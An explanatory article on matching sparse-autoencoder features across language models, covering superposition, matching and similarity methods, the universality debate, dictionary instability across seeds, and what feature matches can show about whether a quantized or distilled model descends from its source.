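# Matching learned features across AI models, and what a match shows about distilled and quantized derivatives

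## What is compared: features, dictionaries and derived models

Feature matching is a family of methods for comparing what two neural networks represent internally. A trained network represents many concepts, such as a colour, a language or a legal citation, in the numbers it computes between input and output. Two networks may represent the same concept with quite different numbers, and a matching method finds which numbers in one correspond to which in the other.

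Feature-matching methods come from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, but they are also relevant to models derived from other models. Developers routinely compress a large model so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or train a small model to imitate a large one. The derivative may behave much like its source, but it may not share anything else with it. Whether feature matching can show that the two are the same model, or that one descends from the other, depends on what the methods compare.

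### Activations and features

Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The layers come in pairs. An attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer processes each token on its own. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

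An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer for a given token. An activation in the residual stream has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70m, a research model with 70 million parameters, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3 8B.

A natural first guess is that each coordinate stands for one concept. Mostly it does not. Single neurons, the individual units of a layer, are often polysemantic: one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activation space, which may run across all the coordinates at once. Such a direction is a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation x as a weighted sum of feature directions,

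x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength at which it is present. They regard this as a well-supported hypothesis about trained networks, and they concede that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to give.

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, which causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up some of every other feature that is present and not at right angles to it. Superposition works as long as features are sparse, with only a few present at once.

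Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose a network has two dimensions and three features to store. It can space them evenly, at 120° to each other:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A dark red, with red at one third and green and blue at zero, gives the activation (0.33, 0). A salmon with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds each gives the same activation, because green and blue together cancel most of the red. If at most two of the three features ever occur together, each activation corresponds to only one color, but the network can no longer represent salmon or white, which require all three.

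### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the feature directions of a trained network in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from a large sample of activations. It is itself a small network with two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each of many candidate features, and the decoder adds up the features' directions at those strengths:

c = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dc = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

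ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, b and D are learned weights, and each column dᵢ of D is a decoder vector, the direction that feature i contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The whole set of features is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and α sets the balance between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss with two restrictions. The encoder and decoder share the same directions (E is D transposed), and every direction has length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Dictionaries are large. For example, the Pythia-70m dictionaries in *Quantifying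 Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) hold 32,768 features for 512 dimensions.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with the three colour directions as the dictionary, b = 0 and α = 0.1:

| Features present | Activation x | Ex | Strengths c | Reconstruction x̂ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red at 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0) | 0.08 |
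| red and green at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.35 |
| all three at 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

With red alone, ReLU removes the interference and the recovery is exact. With red and green together, the right features come out at half their strength. With all three, the directions cancel and nothing comes out, yet the loss is zero, the best of the three rows. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, which is not quite the same as finding the network's features. Shi and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A dictionary is therefore an estimate, and a comparison of two dictionaries is affected by the errors in both.

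### Why coordinates do not line up

When two models have the same architecture and training data but start from different random weights, coordinate 37 of one model's activations has no particular relation to coordinate 37 of the other's. This is partly because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

The order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer does not affect its output. The layer computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ acts on each neuron separately, so swapping two neurons' rows in W₁ and b₁ and their columns in W₂ leaves the output unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) places such permutations at the bottom of a hierarchy of changes that preserve a transformer's function, with rotations and general invertible maps above them.

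Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output on any input. They use an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. They multiply the token vectors by Q, so that every token starts out rotated. They then multiply each layer's input weights by the inverse of Q, which undoes the rotation, and its output weights by Q, which restores it. The last matrix undoes the rotation once more. Between layers, the model divides each vector by its length. Since rotation does not change lengths, dividing a rotated vector by its length gives the same result as dividing first and then rotating. (Many transformers use a more elaborate normalisation, which can first be reduced to this form by changing neighbouring weights.)

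A dictionary trained before the change no longer identifies the right features after it. If the colour model is rotated by 90°, red at 0.8 produces the activation (0, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0). The old SAE then returns green at 0.69 and no red.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found much the same in trained models. An SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructed the activations of another, independently trained copy worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the explained variance (the share of the variation that the SAE reproduces) came within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on its own model. These models are small, and McCann leaves open whether the result replicates above ten billion parameters. The decoder vectors of separately trained dictionaries also matched closely before any rotation, with an average cosine similarity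 above 0.9 (1 means identical directions), which should not happen if the two spaces differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

The space can also be stretched without changing the model's output, at least inside the attention layers. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key weight matrices, so an invertible matrix inserted into one cancels against its inverse in the other. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a study of how to represent networks by their weights, lists these changes of basis among the transformer's symmetries and allows any invertible matrix, including those that distort angles and lengths. A comparison method that tolerates rotations can still fail on a stretched space.

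In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream are not wholly arbitrary. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* describes how some of them take on special significance during training, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates coordinate by coordinate. This significance within a model is no reason to expect coordinate 37 to mean the same thing in two models.

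Differences in architecture also make models harder to compare. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, and Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and 3,584 dimensions, so layer 35 and coordinate 3,000 of the larger model have no counterparts in the smaller one. Lan and colleagues therefore compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other. They compare only models with the same tokenizer, because they pair features by how strongly the features activate on the same tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappiness" whole and another splits it into three pieces, the two models have no common list of tokens to compare. Dictionaries also list their features in arbitrary order, and some features may have no counterpart in the other dictionary.

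### Quantized and distilled models

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. The simplest form is rounding: choose a step size s and replace each weight w by the nearest multiple of it,

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

With a step of s = 0.1, the weights 0.23, −0.71 and 0.48 round to 0.2, −0.7 and 0.5, so the file can store just the step and the integers 2, −7 and 5. Four bits can represent sixteen different integers. Rounding changes each weight within the range by at most half a step. Practical methods refine this rounding. GPTQ, for example, rounds a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded.

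Plain rounding keeps each weight near its old value, so the copy keeps its source's coordinates, but some other quantization methods change them. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models at 4 bits, first rotates the model in the way described above, because a rotation spreads out the few very large values that make rounding coarse. *GLF-Q* (2026) also rotates the residual stream, but in transformers that process images. A rotated copy can differ from its source in every coordinate even before rounding.

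"Distillation" covers two practices. In the older one, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argue that these probabilities contain much more than the right answer: a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but far likelier to do so than to pass for a carrot. To bring out such small differences they compute the probabilities at a raised temperature T,

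qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the network's raw score for answer i and a higher T gives a flatter distribution. On a test of handwritten digits their large network made 67 errors and a small one 146. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. A student that had seen no 3 during distillation still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the experimenters had corrected its bias against that answer.

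When the models are language models, the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution at every token position. The usual loss is the KL divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) for teacher probabilities q and student probabilities p, which is zero only when the two agree. Teacher and student must share a tokenizer, since otherwise their probabilities range over different vocabularies. Even with a shared tokenizer, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, warns that different chat templates (the markup around each turn of a conversation) can silently misalign the positions. Some methods also match the teacher's hidden states or attention scores, which directly constrains the student's internals.

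The newer practice needs only text that the teacher wrote. It goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a machine translation paper that trains a teacher, has it generate outputs for the training set, and trains the student on those outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives this method as a limiting case of probability matching, in which the target puts all its weight on the one token the teacher produced and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning. According to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), this is the standard approach when the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text.

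In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the students learned from 4,000 teacher responses, without access to the teacher's weights, probabilities or hidden states. Training changed only a small set of added weights and left the already trained base model frozen. Such a student gets its architecture, tokenizer and nearly all its weights from the base model, which may come from a different company than the teacher.

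### Three meanings of "the same model"

The question of whether a derivative is the same model as its source may be about common descent. Two models share descent if the derivative's developers started from the source's weights or from those of a shared ancestor, whatever they changed afterwards. Provenance in the wider sense also includes outputs, so a student fine-tuned on another model's text descends from its base through weights and from its teacher through text. Statistical tests for descent usually examine the weights, and they have to account for disguised copies, since a copy with rotated weights looks different but computes the same function.

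The question may instead be about behaviour, meaning whether the two models give the same outputs, or nearly the same probabilities, for the same inputs. Answering it requires choosing a range of inputs and a tolerance for differences. Hinton and colleagues lean towards this reading when they describe a network's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of parameters.

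We can also compare two models' internal features by checking whether the same concepts occur as directions in both, and whether some map carries one set of directions onto the other. The answer depends on which maps are allowed. The rotated colour model has all of the original's directions if rotations are allowed, but none if the coordinates must agree. Tools for this comparison include crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained jointly on the activations of both models.

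Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A fine-tuned model can behave differently from its source despite their shared ancestry. McCann notes that two models can produce identical outputs through entirely different internal pathways. The universality hypothesis holds that separately trained models learn the same features. If so, two models could match closely inside without a common ancestor. The more of that hypothesis is true, the weaker a feature match is as evidence of descent.

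## Pairing features from separately trained dictionaries

Researchers disagree about how far unrelated models share features, and therefore about how much a match can show about whether one model was derived from another. They disagree partly because "universality" covers claims of very different strength.

### Strong, weak and analogous universality

Lan and colleagues borrow a distinction from Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023). Strong universality is the claim that models with similar training develop the same features and the same circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). Weak universality is the claim that models learn the same general principles but may implement them quite differently. Lan and colleagues defend a version of the weak claim that they call analogous feature universality, which holds that even if two dictionaries contain different features, the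 relations among those features match. They illustrate this with the same right triangle in two models, its corners labeled A, B and C in one and X, Y and Z in the other, possibly in a different order.

The best-known claim of convergence, and a much bolder one, comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that networks with different architectures, training data and even modalities (kinds of input, such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its reasons are that fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for just a few, that larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and that deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

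Huh and colleagues compared how vision and language models arrange inputs, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten nearest images in a vision model's activation space. For its caption, they listed the ten nearest captions in a language model's activation space. The score is the average share of entries that the two lists have in common. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remainder is noise or real difference. They also acknowledge that models cannot converge fully if their inputs carry different information.

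Several groups re-tested the hypothesis in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons unrelated models can look alike. Many similarity scores have a chance level that grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models score higher even when their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, repeat the whole analysis on each shuffle (including the choice of the best layers), and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. The correction reduced the correlation between language model quality and centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that compares all pairwise similarities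 at once, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Neighbour overlap can overstate how similar two models are when the collection is small, since they may agree on the nearest picture only because nothing nearer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They conclude that the two share little beyond coarse categories. However, overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable, and a derivative usually has the same modality as its source.

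In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. They connected all inputs by the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models agreed more on which links it contains. The agreement was weaker when they also required the links to have similar lengths. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the neighbour-based one. They also find that the trend in CKA keeps its direction after correction if one compares fixed layers instead of the best ones. They think the studies disagree because some use stricter criteria than others, and that whether overall geometry converges is still an open question.

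Other critics doubt that similarity scores measure learning at all. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes part of the similarity between models to shared architecture. This seems right, because it reports a CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlation alone cannot settle what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that representations could not converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not itself a representation.

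The strong claim is therefore far from established, and a feature match could still be informative about descent. But all these studies compare how models arrange inputs, and none matches a particular feature in one model with a particular feature in another.

### From shared tokens to pairs

To pair features, researchers run both models on the same text and record how strongly every dictionary feature is active at every token. Feature i of model A then has a list of strengths aᵢ(t), one for each token t, and feature j of model B has a list bⱼ(t). The Pearson correlation of the two lists is

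rᵢⱼ = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ) / (N σᵢ σⱼ)

where N is the number of tokens, āᵢ and b̄ⱼ are the average strengths, and σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations. It is 1 if the two strengths always rise and fall together in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The formula contains no activation coordinates, so the two models may have different widths, and rotating a model together with its dictionary changes nothing.

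Suppose each dictionary has three features, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The simplest rule is best match, which pairs each A feature with the B feature that has the highest correlation in its row. A1 and A2 both go to B1, A3 goes to B3, and B2 is left over. The result also depends on the direction of matching. Starting from the B features, B1 and B2 both go to A1, and A2 is left over.

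One-to-one assignment allows each feature only one partner and maximises the total correlation. Here the best assignment is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25. Moving A1 to its second-best partner lowers its correlation by 0.1, whereas moving A2 to its second-best partner would lower its correlation by 0.65. Keeping A1 with B1 gives a total of at most 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7.

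With three features there are only six assignments to try. With thousands, researchers use the Hungarian algorithm. Every complete assignment uses exactly one entry from each column, so subtracting the same number from a whole column lowers all totals equally and leaves the best assignment unchanged. If we subtract 0.1 from the B1 column, the first row becomes (0.8, 0.8, 0.1) and the second (0.75, 0.2, 0.1). A1's entries for B1 and B2 are now equal, so every row can have its highest entry without a conflict, and that assignment must be the best. The algorithm finds such adjustments systematically. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) uses it to compare dictionaries and reports the proportion of features they share.

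Neither rule is right for every dictionary. Best match can give several features the same partner. Assignment between dictionaries of equal size gives every feature a partner, even one with no real counterpart, so the weak pairs must be removed afterwards. Lan and colleagues use best match and then discard the many-to-one pairs. In the example, this would leave only A3–B3, the weakest of the three matches.

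Both rules also have trouble when one dictionary splits a feature that the other keeps whole. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues work out the idealised case in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), using a similarity ρ that resembles the correlation above but does not subtract the averages. If two features divide the activity of a third equally between them, each has a similarity of √½ ≈ 0.71 to the whole. With four equal parts, the similarity drops to 0.5. One-to-one assignment would match one part to the whole and either leave the others unmatched or pair them with unrelated features.

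Their alternative is optimal transport, which can divide a feature among several partners. Each feature gets a weight, its share of the dictionary's total squared strength. The method then looks for amounts Pⱼₖ to send from feature j to feature k that minimise

Σⱼₖ Pⱼₖ cⱼₖ, with cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

on the condition that each feature sends out and receives exactly its weight. (A further term smooths the solution.) In the split above, half of the original feature's weight goes to each part, as it should.

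Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that two features can have the same decoder vector but never be active on the same input, or always be active together, in fixed proportion, but have decoder vectors at right angles. Both can happen even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Highly correlated activity therefore does not guarantee that paired features have corresponding directions in the two models, which has to be checked separately.

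### Comparing the arrangement of paired features

Coordinates do not line up between models, so Lan and colleagues compare the arrangement of all the paired features at once instead of comparing decoder vectors one by one. They stack the decoder vectors of A's features as the rows of a matrix X, and their partners' decoder vectors, in the same order, as the rows of a matrix Y. They then compute two scores.

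Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well positions in one arrangement predict positions in the other. It first uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the rows of each matrix vary most, and drops the minor ones as noise. It then chooses one axis in each space so that the features' positions along one axis correlate as strongly as possible with their partners' positions along the other. It repeats this with further axes, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Because the axes can point in any direction, rotating either space doesn't change the result. Stretching a space doesn't change it either, as long as the dropped directions stay the same.

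Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. For every two features i and j of model A it computes

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

and does the same for their partners in model B. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Suppose that in model A the features for "king" and "queen" are 0.6 apart, "queen" and "banana" 1.2, and "king" and "banana" 1.3. If the distances in model B are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4, their order is the same and the score is 1. Rotation does not affect RSA either, but uneven stretching can, because it may change the order of the distances. RSA is in this respect the stricter test.

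Both scores need a baseline because some agreement arises by chance. Lan and colleagues shuffle the partners, recompute the scores and check how often a random pairing scores as well as the real one.

### What Lan and colleagues found

The comparisons used between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of web text. These are the SVCCA scores for some of the layer pairs, after filtering:

| Models | Layers | SVCCA | Feature pairs kept |
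|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | about 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 10–30% |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | 2 and 3 | 0.35 | about 10% |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | 25 and 25 | 0.30 | 7% |

Random pairing scored less than 0.01 in both Gemma comparisons, so chance does not explain the agreement. The RSA scores were much lower, 0.25 for the first pair of models and 0.195 for the second, but still well above the score of about 0.0004 from random pairing. The paired features have a clear linear relation, but the distances between features in one model agree only weakly with the corresponding distances in the other. Middle layers generally matched best, and the first layer did not match significantly in any model.

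Lan and colleagues also used keywords to select groups of features for particular concepts, then compared each group across models. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA and 228 features for time scored 0.59. The random baselines were 0.15 and 0.05, respectively. Baselines rise as groups shrink, which is consistent with the analysis of Gröger and colleagues, so part of the difference between the two scores comes from group size. On RSA, 32 features for the names of months scored 0.76, but 32 features for countries scored only 0.10. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the country features did not score significantly higher than random pairing even on SVCCA.

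The instruction-tuned Gemma, the only derivative in the table that Lan and colleagues compare with its own base model, scores highest, but its lead over two models of different sizes is modest. The two Llama models have the same number of layers and dimensions but score far lower. Their comparison used a late layer, where Gemma and Pythia also score low, and dictionaries of different types and sizes. A single SVCCA score depends on the choice of layer and the quality of the dictionaries as well as the relationship between the models, and no threshold separates derivatives from other models.

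One control tests whether the matches merely reflect the statistics of text. Lan and colleagues gave Pythia-70m random weights everywhere except in the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and trained SAEs on the result. These SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as SAEs for the real model, with an average explained variance of 0.71 against 0.75. Yet the features of the two hardly matched, and the filters left only 1% of the pairs, so training evidently matters. The control is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it used less thoroughly trained dictionaries, which kept only 2–4% of pairs in other comparisons too. It also compares a random model with a trained one, whereas measuring how much similarity comes from architecture alone would require comparing two random models, the case in which *Convergence Without Understanding* found the higher CKA.

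### What the filters and the tokenizer leave out

All these scores depend on which pairs Lan and colleagues keep. They drop features that respond strongly to spaces, line breaks, padding or common punctuation. They keep a pair only if the two features share a keyword among the five tokens that activate each most strongly. They also drop many-to-one pairs and pairs with a correlation below 0.1.

Two features that are both active on punctuation can correlate even though they represent different things, because a model's activation at a punctuation mark may carry information about the earlier text. For example, the activation at the exclamation mark may carry information about names in "I am BOB!" and about food in "that cat ate!"

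The effect of this filter is clearest in a test where Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs, from different random starting points, on one small model that had been trained on children's stories. Removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain does not come from having fewer pairs. But a test within one model cannot show how much of the agreement between two models depends on the filter.

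Dropping many-to-one pairs raised the score between layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m from 0.03 to the 0.35 shown in the table above. Most other layer pairs gained only a little, and a few scored lower.

The filters also discard most features. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, they reduce 32,768 features to 8,170 pairs, and dropping the many-to-one pairs leaves 4,796, or about 15% of the original number. The keyword rule selects pairs that already agree in one respect, but the result is not circular, because SVCCA compares decoder vectors rather than tokens, and the random baseline shuffles the same selected features. Still, the scores describe only a minority of features, chosen for their agreement, so a derivative could differ from its source in every discarded feature without lowering the score.

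Using the proportion of surviving pairs to measure similarity instead would be misleading, because it can be lower for two dictionaries of the same model than for dictionaries of different models. When Lan and colleagues compared two of their own dictionaries for Pythia-70m, one with twice as many features as the other, only 3.5% of the pairs survived on average, a smaller proportion than between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

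The models must also share a tokenizer, which rules out comparing, say, a Gemma model with a Llama model. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning instead, which worked in some cases and failed in others. A quantized copy normally keeps its source's tokenizer, so among derivatives the restriction matters mostly for a student that learned only from its teacher's text and uses its own base model's tokenizer. Researchers can pair that student's features with the base model's but often not with the teacher's, although the comparison with the teacher is more interesting.

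### Transformers and Mamba

If architecture caused most of the similarity, features should match poorly between models with different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and instead carries information forward in an internal state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and training data, and both have 768 dimensions.

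Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features for each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on a million tokens and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer. For comparison, they repeated the search in a second Pythia with a different random seed and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
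|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.74 |
| features of a Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| a second set of SAE features for the same Pythia | 0.81 |

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95, but single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another architecture, gave similar but slightly lower results.

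Mamba's average is somewhat inflated, because taking the best of many candidates raises a score even when nothing matches. With twice as many layers, Mamba had about 590,000 candidates, against 295,000 in the second Pythia. More importantly, the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex patterns typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features in a pair responded to the same theme at different strengths. Below 0.2, most features had no recognisable meaning. Two models that process the same tokens will probably both have features for common words, whatever their history.

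These averages make it hard to tell whether one model descends from another. Pythia and Mamba share no weights and have different architectures, yet their average is only 0.07 below the 0.81 for two dictionaries trained on the same model. Dictionary training alone accounts for the gap between 0.81 and 1. A derivative with an average of, say, 0.78 could be a slightly altered copy or a separate model trained on the same data.

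Models with matching features can still use different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues examined how a transformer and Mamba continue a repeated sequence, where the model should predict B after "A B … A". In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each token, and a second head uses this to find what followed the first A. Mamba does something similar without attention heads, mainly in layer 17. Replacing that layer's state with one from a text containing a different B lowered Mamba's raw score for the right answer by 8 to 10 points. Mamba also stores the connection between A and B one token later, at the token after B, which Wang and colleagues could not explain.

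## How much two dictionaries of the same model differ

Two dictionaries of the same model don't match perfectly, so a dictionary is not a plain list of the model's features. This limits any feature-by-feature comparison between models, because a feature that seems to be missing from a derivative may be present in the derivative and missing only from its dictionary.

### Two random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed, which determines an SAE's starting weights. On a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features per dictionary, only about 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary. On Pythia-160m, with 32,768 features per dictionary, the share was 42%.

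Both SAEs take activations from the same model, so they share coordinates and their directions can be compared without a map. Each feature has a decoder vector and an encoder vector, which is the row of E that determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm to pair all the features one-to-one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. They count a feature as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

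Some of the features without a counterpart are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Training more SAEs reduces the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight.

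### How often a feature reappears

A comparison of two SAEs cannot show whether a missing feature is usually missing or was just unlucky once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation (here 64) and set the rest to zero. For each feature i of one SAE they estimate a reappearance probability,

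p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

where Xᵢ is the number of other SAEs with at least one decoder vector whose cosine similarity to feature i's is 0.7 or more.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above what chance would typically produce, even though it allows an angle of up to 46°. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on Pythia-70m by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, after which no pair reached 0.7.

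The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near the mean. About half were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and roughly a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, even though automatic descriptions of them could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the model learned, and a feature with a plausible description may not be stable.

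### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much unstable features matter by masking them (setting their strengths to zero). Unstable features are active on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. Masking the unstable features still barely changed the explained variance, while masking the stable ones lowered it substantially. The result was the same when they put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "wr". Stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

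Although unstable features rarely reappear one by one, together they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues measure how many dimensions a set of decoder vectors occupies by its effective rank,

exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

where pₖ is the k-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, divided by the sum of all the singular values. Vectors spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions have an effective rank of 100. For equally large sets of features, the effective rank was 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features.

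Subspaces this large inevitably overlap a good deal. A random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures about 65% of the variation on average. It is more convincing that the directions from one SAE fitted the other SAEs about as well as the one they came from.

An artificial example shows how two dictionaries of the same model can differ. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs trained on sums of these features recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Many different sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the same vectors, and each SAE learns a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in real models arises this way.

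Stable features seem to be individual features rather than arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. Lim and colleagues found that the strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best match was almost uncorrelated.

### Why the rates range from 30% to 75%

The reappearance probability, averaged over all features, is the average share of features that have a match in one other SAE, so the 75% and the 30% measure the same kind of thing. Both groups used TopK SAEs, but their matching rules, models and dictionary sizes differed.

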